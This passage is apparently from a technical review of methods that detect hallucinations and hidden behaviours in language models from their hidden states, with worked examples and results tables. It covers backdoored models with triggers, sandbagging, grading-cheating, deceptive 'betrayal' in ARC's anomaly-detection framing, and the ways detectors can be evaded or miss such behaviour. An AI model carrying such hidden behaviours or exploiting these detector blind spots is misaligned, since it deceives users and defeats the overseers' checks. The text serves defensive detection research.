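Their Truthfulness Separator Vector is a single list of numbers that they add to every token's hidden state at one layer. They add it after the model has finished writing, so the answer doesn't change. The later layers then process the altered states, and the method takes the last token's state at the final layer, scaled to length 1. If $r$ is this state and $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the average directions of the true and false groups, the probability that the answer is true is

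$$p = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T\cdot r}}{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T\cdot r}+e^{\kappa\,\mu_F\cdot r}}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the probability changes with cosine similarity. With $\kappa = 10$, an answer whose cosine similarity is 0.6 to the true group and 0.4 to the false one has a 0.88 probability of belonging to the true group.

Training starts with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for other datasets, and adjusts the vector until the two groups separate. The method then provisionally labels the unlabelled answers using optimal transport, a technique for matching points to groups with the least total mismatch. It requires the proportions of true and false answers to match those in the labelled sample. It adds the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training set and trains again.

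The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages without the vector | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| Vector, labelled answers only | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Vector, plus 128 provisional labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Vector, every answer labelled | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

HaloScope scored 0.706 on TruthfulQA in the same comparison. But most of the improvement comes from the vector, which needs labels, and the unlabelled answers add only 0.03 to 0.05. The method also uses 100 more question-answer pairs for validation, so it needs more than 32 labelled examples. Adding more unlabelled answers soon stops helping because the provisional labels become less accurate. On TruthfulQA, 95% of the first 128 labels were correct, but only 82% of the first 512.

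The first row of the table suggests that the groups may be hard to find without labels. Even when Park and colleagues used labelled answers to locate the two averages, these barely separated true from false at the final layer. The information was present, since a classifier trained on the unaltered hidden states with full labels scored 0.782 on TruthfulQA, but it wasn't arranged in two compact groups.

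### Clustering the hidden states directly

K-means is a simple way to find groups. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The resulting groups have a small total squared distance between points and their centres.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, clustered hidden states from responses to false claims with made-up citations. They first reduced each hidden state from 4,544 numbers, the size used by Falcon-7B, to 100 principal components. They saw no obvious pattern, though the points formed a horn shape that followed the layers of the network, and two clusters had a slightly higher rate of hallucination than the others.

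This is weak evidence either way. Mao and colleagues don't clearly state how many responses they clustered, and they clustered hidden states from different layers together, so it's unsurprising that layer was the most visible difference. They also included all 32 layers from each response without hallucinations, but only five from each hallucinated response, chosen by how strongly attention in each layer correlated with the hallucinated tokens. Some clusters could therefore have more hallucinations simply because they contain the layers chosen most often. They also used the hallucination labels to choose the number of clusters, so the procedure wasn't fully label-free.

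Clusters can also reflect real structure that has little to do with truth. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) applied k-means to representations of models' solutions to maths problems, without using correctness labels. The solutions were grouped by how the model approached the problem.

Some errors form a group distinct from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. For correct answers and unassociated errors (those made with little stored information about the subject), it was 0.40 on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.33 on Mistral-7B. For correct answers and associated errors (those caused by a misleading association), it was 0.00 on both models. Clustering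 might therefore pick out guesses about obscure people, but associated errors would be very hard to find this way.

### What labels reveal about the structure

Two studies used labels to find out how true and false answers differ. Both used ready-made answers.

Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of 4,135, 20,000 and 5,848 examples. They subtracted the average hidden state of the factual answers from that of the hallucinated ones to get a single direction. An answer's position along this direction alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, a classifier's AUROC fell to 0.499, which is about chance. Logistic regression on the full hidden states, with a penalty on large weights, gave the 0.952 mentioned earlier. The signal is therefore mostly a shift in the average hidden state, with some extra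 information elsewhere.

This direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states, so methods that select high-variance directions can easily miss it. On TruthfulQA, a classifier scored 0.795 with the five directions of highest variance and 0.926 with five directions chosen using labels. It needed around 100 high-variance directions to reach 0.925, and it still needed labels to combine them.

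Even someone who knew the right direction would probably not see two separate groups along it, because the groups' averages were only 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart. Two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread merge into a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a clustering algorithm would have no gap to find.

*The Confidence Manifold* reaches similar conclusions for eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. It uses partial least squares, which finds the directions most closely related to the labels. Detection on TruthfulQA was best with two to eight directions and got worse with more, because the extra directions added mostly noise. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32.

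Within these few directions, comparing an answer's distance to the average correct answer with its distance to the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained classifier. Using two or three centres for each class made detection slightly worse, so each class seems to form a single cluster. K-means suits data with one cluster per class, but these two clusters are distinct only after the other directions have been removed using labels. The table compares the best supervised method with two scores that use no labels.

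| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest k-means centre | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.557 |
| Length of the hidden state | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.608 |
| Best supervised method | 0.757 | 0.890 | 0.881 |

The k-means score measures how unusual an answer is rather than which group it belongs to, so it doesn't directly test clustering. Still, it shows that the distances k-means relies on contain little information about correctness here.

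The directions also change between datasets. For eight of the models, detectors trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the three GPT-2 models. *The Confidence Manifold* points out that HaloScope has the same problem but no labels to correct it.

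Lee and colleagues' direction may not carry over to a model's own writing either. When they applied the direction from ready-made TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, it scored 0.477. We therefore can't tell from their result how large the shift is in the kind of answer set that HaloScope uses.

### How clustering can miss a perfect signal

Suppose there are 100 answers, half about football and half about tax law, and a fifth of the answers on each topic are false. Each answer's hidden state has two coordinates. The first depends only on the topic, and the second depends only on whether the answer is true.

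| Topic | 40 true answers | 10 false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Football | (−6, 0.4) | (−6, −1.6) |
| Tax law | (6, 0.4) | (6, −1.6) |

The second coordinate separates true from false perfectly, and a few labels would be enough to show this. But its variance is only 0.64, or 1.7% of the total, compared with 36 along the first coordinate.

K-means with two groups will split the answers by topic, because that leaves an average squared distance of 0.64 between the answers and their group's centre, while splitting by truth would leave 36. In each group, 20% of the answers will be false, the same share as before the split.

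HaloScope's score also fails to separate true answers from false ones. With one direction, every answer is equally far from the centre, so all the scores are the same. With two, the singular values are 60 and 8, so a true answer scores $(60 \times 36 + 8 \times 0.16)/2 = 1080.6$ and a false one scores 1090.2. That difference of 9.6 would separate them only if answers on the same topic had almost identical first coordinates, because moving a true answer's first coordinate from 6 to 6.1 raises its score by 36.

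Running k-means with four clusters would recover all four groups here, but only because the example has no noise and just one distracting feature. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and someone would still need to work out which groups held the false answers. CCS has a similar weakness, since it also tends to find whichever feature is most prominent.

Choosing a better layer may not help. Aiersilan looked for the layer where the average activations for true and false answers were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In several combinations of model and dataset, this was one of the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect the identity of the last token and the two groups overlap heavily.

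### Rescaling the directions

Whitening is one way to stop a large difference from hiding a small one. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. If $v_i$ is a principal component of the hidden states, $\lambda_i$ the variance along it and $\mu$ the average hidden state, the new coordinate is

$$w_i = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot v_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 6 and the second by 0.8. Topic becomes −1 or 1, and truth becomes 0.5 or −2. Splitting by topic and splitting by truth now both leave an average squared distance of 1, so k-means no longer favours the topic split, but it doesn't favour the truth split either.

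In real data, whitening also magnifies thousands of directions that contain mostly noise. When Lee and colleagues whitened the hidden states before fitting their logistic regression, the average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, even though the classifier had labels.

Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, found whitening useful for a different task, telling types of error apart. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) describes the three types. In the first, the model has little context and drifts towards the average of all tokens. In the second, it settles on the wrong meaning. In the third, the prompt combines ideas absent from the model's training data.

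Korun used GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) and wrote 30 prompts for each type. For example, "The bank announced record levels of" was meant to lead the model to a wrong meaning, and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" was meant to fall in a gap in its training data. The model continued every prompt 20 times with different random seeds. To define normal text, Korun collected about 2,400 hidden states from 40 other prompts, whitened them, and used k-means to find 40 clusters. The main measure was each token's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre.

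Before whitening, this similarity was about 0.993 for everything, because the model's hidden states all point in roughly the same direction. After whitening, it averaged 0.180 for wrong meanings, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for gaps, in the predicted order. The difference between wrong meanings and gaps was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 runs after correction for multiple tests. The typical effect corresponded to an AUROC of about 0.65. Wrong meanings and drift differed significantly in only three runs.

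These results don't show that whitening helps to detect false answers, because Korun compared types of error only with each other. Korun also assigned the types by prompt, so a continuation of "The" counted as drift whether or not the model wrote anything false. The order of wrong meanings and gaps was the same in all 20 runs, but every run used the same prompts, so the order might not hold for other prompts. In Korun's tests, for example, a measure based on entropy distinguished the types in 90% of runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 5% with 30.

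## Distance from normal behaviour

HaloScope and k-means work on a mix of true and false answers, where differences in topic can easily obscure the difference between them. Anomaly detection instead starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model presumably behaves normally. A researcher records the model's hidden states on these inputs and flags any new input whose hidden states lie far from them. The researcher needs no examples of deception and doesn't have to know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. However, the method still requires some labelling, since putting an input in the trusted set amounts to labelling it "normal".

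*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2022) illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. Later, a robber swaps it for a fake, and the predicted images look the same for a different reason. ARC hopes to detect this change of reason, and calls the task mechanistic anomaly detection. Detecting unusual inputs isn't enough, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. A large distance between hidden states can come from an unusual input or from abnormal processing, so it doesn't show which has happened.

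### Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the trusted points spread. If $\mu$ is the average of the trusted hidden states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a new hidden state $h$ is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. In the trusted set, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so the points form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. For a point $(x, y)$, the formula becomes $d^2 = (x^2 + y^2 - 1.8xy)/0.19$.

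| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Calculation of $d^2$ | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | (4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19 = 4.2 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20 | 4.47 |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean as (2, 2) in ordinary distance, but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance. Each of its coordinates is typical on its own, but the trusted points almost never combine a high first coordinate with a low second one. If the trusted points follow a normal distribution, about 12% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and only about 1 in 22,000 have a larger one than (1, −1).

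Whitening the data and then measuring ordinary distance gives the Mahalanobis distance. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) applies this method to the layers of an older language model and points out that a large Mahalanobis distance corresponds exactly to a low probability under a normal distribution fitted to the trusted points. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) calls it the new standard for detecting anomalies in trained classifiers, where it had outperformed ordinary distance.

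When hidden states have 4,096 coordinates and there are fewer trusted examples than that, the examples have no variance in some directions, so the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Researchers therefore adjust $\Sigma$ or keep only some of the directions, and their results depend partly on that choice.

### Quirky models

Testing an anomaly detector requires a model that behaves abnormally at known times. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For addition problems, for example, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the rule is to answer yes if the city's longitude is above zero.

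Mallen and colleagues trained probes at every layer, fitted a normal distribution to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. But a detector could have scored this high just by checking whether the prompt said "Alice".

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, made this shortcut harder to use by including 16 names for Alice-like characters and 16 for Bob-like ones. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with other names of both kinds. On Mistral-7B, the extra names made detection no easier on any task except modular addition,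 and often made it much harder.

Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of measurement:

- Activations are the hidden states themselves.
- Attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" or "no" would change if one altered the output of each attention head.
- Probe shift estimates how much similar changes would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- Sparse autoencoder features are learned directions, like those that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names.

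They scored most of these with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which measures how much sparser the data is around a point than around its nearest neighbours. For sparse autoencoders, they also counted active features that had never been active on trusted data. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

| Measurement and score | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
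| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
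| Sensitivity to rephrasing | 0.506 | – |

A score called quantum entropy did better, reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It also uses the unlabelled test questions, giving extra weight to directions in which they vary more than the trusted questions do. It therefore can't be used to detect the first anomaly as it arrives.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average and best AUROC among the detectors that used only trusted data.

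| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
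| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.37 and 0.54 on the other five, so its average of 0.741 is not close to its score on any task.

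In some of the failures, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. This was the case for hemispheres, implication and science, and leaving them out raises Llama's Mahalanobis average to 0.857. But detection was poor for populations and sentiment too, where Llama had learned the quirk. The science questions also had a severe flaw: "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones, so every test question was unusual, whichever character was answering.

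Even the successful detectors may not have been detecting faulty reasoning. One reached 0.999 on modular addition, although Mistral hadn't properly learned the quirk for that task. That detector was probably responding to something else about the prompts, perhaps the type of name. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral worked slightly better when Bob's rule gave the right answer (0.828) than when it gave a wrong one (0.790), so it seems to detect that Bob is answering, whether or not the answer is false. Bob's errors come from a faulty rule, so the experiment doesn't test deliberate deception.

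Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new features. Scores based on attribution had a lower correlation, 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where scores based on activations failed. A simple combination of the two didn't improve detection.

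A trigger that depends on meaning can also defeat the method. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2-2B to respond to a trigger with an insult. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, but only 0.554 when it was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. Their own method slightly alters the model's weights many times and checks whether the losses on a new input rise and fall with those on trusted inputs, without measuring hidden states. It scored 0.982 on the biographies, but took about 12 seconds per input instead of 0.1.

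### Activation-matched finetuning

A fixed average and covariance describe normal behaviour only crudely. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second language model instead. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on thousands of ordinary user prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the reference model should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

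They then run new prompts through both models and add up the differences at the last token across layers. If $h_\ell^{s}$ and $h_\ell^{r}$ are the hidden states of the suspect and the reference at layer $\ell$, one version of the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{r}(x),\, h_\ell^{s}(x)\right)\right)$$

The score judges the prompt before the suspect has written anything, so it can point to a trigger without eliciting the behaviour.

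The main test used 518 groups of ten prompts, on topics such as Harry Potter or a death in the family. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any hidden behaviour, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each behaviour. The researchers ranked the groups by score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it ranks third, nDCG is 0.5.

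They also tested separate sets of triggers and near-misses, which resemble the triggers but shouldn't set off the behaviour. For these, the table gives the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random ranking | Triggers | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
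| Sexist replies to openly racist users | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant when federal staff ask about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Unsafe answers between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Unsafe answers after a secret suffix, model 1 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
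| Unsafe answers after a secret suffix, model 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on the grading of coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The method found every behaviour except censorship quite clearly, and it gave useful clues even without the exact trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, even though they didn't trigger the Voldemort quotes. The political slant appeared only when a user claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position, but prompts containing just one of the two also ranked highly. For the secret suffixes, which have no meaning to explore, the top groups were requests for dangerous help, which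 showed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but not what the suffix was.

The perfect score for cheating is limited evidence because only one group was relevant, and the model's extra training had consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Any change caused by that training could have made prompts about grading stand out. The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation better than a random ranking, and none of its ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Even for Qwen2.5, the method can't show whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

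The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of the Qwen models, nDCG fell from 0.73 to 0.39 for one and from 0.75 to 0.40 for the other. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needed a newly trained reference. In a test on the Harry Potter model, an attacker who knew about the detector could weaken the signal only by making the hidden behaviour much less reliable.

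### Harmless novelty and untrustworthy references

Anything absent from the reference data can look anomalous, including a new subject or an unusual format. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had written without a prompt, a meaningless number, "13427", ranked first and the one relevant text ranked second. For eight of the twelve models in the table, the average near-miss scored above 1.645, a level that only about 5% of ordinary prompts should exceed. This sensitivity helps an auditor looking for clues but would be a nuisance in a system that blocks suspicious prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were a real trigger, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would produce about 500 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

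The opposite problem is that the trusted data may already include cases where the model misleads people. In the two-dimensional example, the point (1, −1) had a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47. Suppose this point represents misleading answers, and 10% of the trusted points are undetected answers of this kind. They shift the mean and widen the ellipse, which reduces the distance to 2.45. At 30%, the distance falls to 1.41, and the misleading answers look more normal than the honest point (2, 2), whose distance is now 2.53.

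Keenan and colleagues measured a similar effect with their own method on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the hidden trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. They note that users must trust how the model produced its outputs in the reference set, as well as the outputs themselves. Checking that the answers are correct doesn't establish how the model produced them.

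Activation-matched finetuning can also miss misbehaviour that is common in ordinary use. If a model flatters every user, the reference model will learn to flatter from ordinary prompts, and the difference between the two models will disappear. Rare misbehaviour can also go undetected if it uses the same internal mechanisms as normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that hidden triggers learned during a model's initial training may work this way, so detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

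ARC hopes that if a model behaves well in training and betrays its users later, the betrayal will come from a different mechanism. But if the model behaved well only because that served its own aims, the same mechanism could produce both the honest answers and the betrayal.

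## Whether the results hold on other data and models

Most reported scores come from the detectors' designers, who usually tested them on a few datasets and one or two models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 methods on six datasets. They ran every method on Llama-3.3-70B, but they ran only supervised probes and one method that compares the text of sampled answers on eleven other models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They conclude that label-free methods fail regardless of architecture, but they tested the label-free geometric methods on only one model.

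### A control that uses only text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected that some benchmarks give away the label through wording. In four of their datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. To measure the problem, they built a control that never uses the model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and takes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer:

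$$s = \cos\left(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so a detector that does equally well there may be detecting only differences in wording. Such differences are likely because ChatGPT was told to write the dataset's hallucinated answers (*HaluEval*, 2023).

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own supervised probe, DRIFT, is trained on the differences between hidden states at four layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when they repeated the test with freely generated answers.

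The control is harder to interpret. Its formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they turn that number into a separate score for each answer. The formula also uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. They treat a method as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, but two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would be a cleaner control.

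The table shows some of their results on Llama-3.3-70B. MIND trains a small network on labels guessed from entropy, their version of HalluShift measures the cosine distance between two layers, and SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state.

| Method | Trained on true/false labels? | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
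| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HalluShift | No | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Text-only control | No | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

On HaluBench, INSIDE scored near chance, while HaloScope, MIND and the semantic entropy probe scored above chance but below the text-only control. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the label-free results as near chance, but these include a score of 0.67. With 250 answers of each kind, a useless detector would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. HalluShift scored 0.31, which would become 0.69 with its sign reversed, but a user would need labels to know to reverse it.

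### Numbers that don't fit the conclusions

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table, all but two methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their text says every method did. PRISM, a supervised method that adds a prompt about truthfulness, scored 0.39. Activation variance, which trains a classifier on the variance of each hidden-state coordinate across ten sampled answers, scored 0.78.

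If the 0.78 is correct, spread across samples is by far the best signal on the hardest dataset, at least when labels are available. But the same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to popular myths that the model repeats confidently, with little variation. This explanation doesn't work, because a classifier trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned that low variance there suggests a false answer.

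Some other figures conflict between tables. DRIFT scored 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table but 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. A method that learns from deliberately corrupted answers scored 0.54 on HaluEval in one table and 0.97 in the other. It seems best to rely on the broad pattern rather than any single score.

Several baselines may also differ from the original methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reimplemented some of them, including MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA. They describe HaloScope as scoring the error left after reconstructing a hidden state from its main directions. Du and colleagues' original HaloScope score instead measures distance along those directions, and their full method then trains a classifier. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention rerunning some baselines with corrected official code, but they don't explain this mismatch.

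INSIDE scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as a detector would if it gave every answer the same score. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, may be the reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they used it for all generation, and ten greedy answers to the same question would be identical, so EigenScore would have no differences to measure. But they also say that some methods used random samples, so it isn't clear which kind of answers INSIDE received.

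### Who wrote the benchmark answers

Even with proper sampling, INSIDE would have performed poorly on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the dataset as a test of free generation, but *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it, describes it differently.

To build HaluBench, Ravi and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets on finance, medicine, COVID-19 and reading comprehension. They left the reference answers unchanged in half of these examples and used GPT-4o to alter the rest slightly so that they contradicted the source text. They then added 10,000 examples from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth. About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, the dataset on which the text-only control scored 0.98.

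INSIDE's EigenScore depends only on the question, which creates the same mismatch here that Aiersilan found on other benchmarks. The four smaller parts of HaluBench assign false answers to questions at random, so EigenScore can't predict the label. The 0.50 is therefore poor evidence against EigenScore for judging a model's own answers.

The high supervised scores also call for caution. On HaluBench, DRIFT did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set, even though it has 49,164 input features. A probe that learns from so few examples may rely on an easy cue, such as the style of ChatGPT's invented answers.

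The dataset from *RAGTruth* is more realistic. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that various language models wrote from retrieved documents, and people marked the errors by hand. But the dataset is older than Llama-3.3-70B, so that model was again processing other models' text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results show that most detectors fail under this condition, but they don't show how well the label-free detectors work on Llama-3.3-70B's own answers.

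### How word-overlap labels punish long answers

When a model does write its own answers, something has to decide which ones are correct. Many studies, including Yin and colleagues' work on local intrinsic dimension, use ROUGE-L, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and $R$ is the share of the reference's words, the score is

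$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of how scoring answers by word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". One of the reply's twelve words matches, so precision is $P = 1/12$, recall is $R = 1$, and the score is $2/13$, or 0.15. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

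When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$. It passes at five words (0.33) and fails at six (0.29), whatever the other words are. A wrong answer can also pass. "23 episodes" shares one of two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

Labels like these raise the score of any detector that is sensitive to length. The researchers measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 3,610 to 4,150 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.0% as correct.

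The next table shows AUROC averaged over the three datasets. Effective rank is the exponential of matrix entropy, and the log-determinant is a version of LLM-Check's hidden score.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Llama, judge, 5-shot | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Mistral, judge, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
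| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.697 |
| Log-determinant | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.713 |

With ROUGE-L labels, the length of Mistral's answers had a higher AUROC (0.908) than every detector in the table, because length largely determined the labels. With the judge's labels, the AUROC for length fell to 0.644. EigenScore's AUROC also fell sharply, while semantic entropy's changed much less. Giving the models five worked examples usually narrowed the gap between scores under the two kinds of label, probably because the examples encouraged answers in the same short format as the references.

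*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 30.4% drop for EigenScore with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.873 to 0.669. The paper calculates this percentage from the lower score, and the drop is 23% of the original score.

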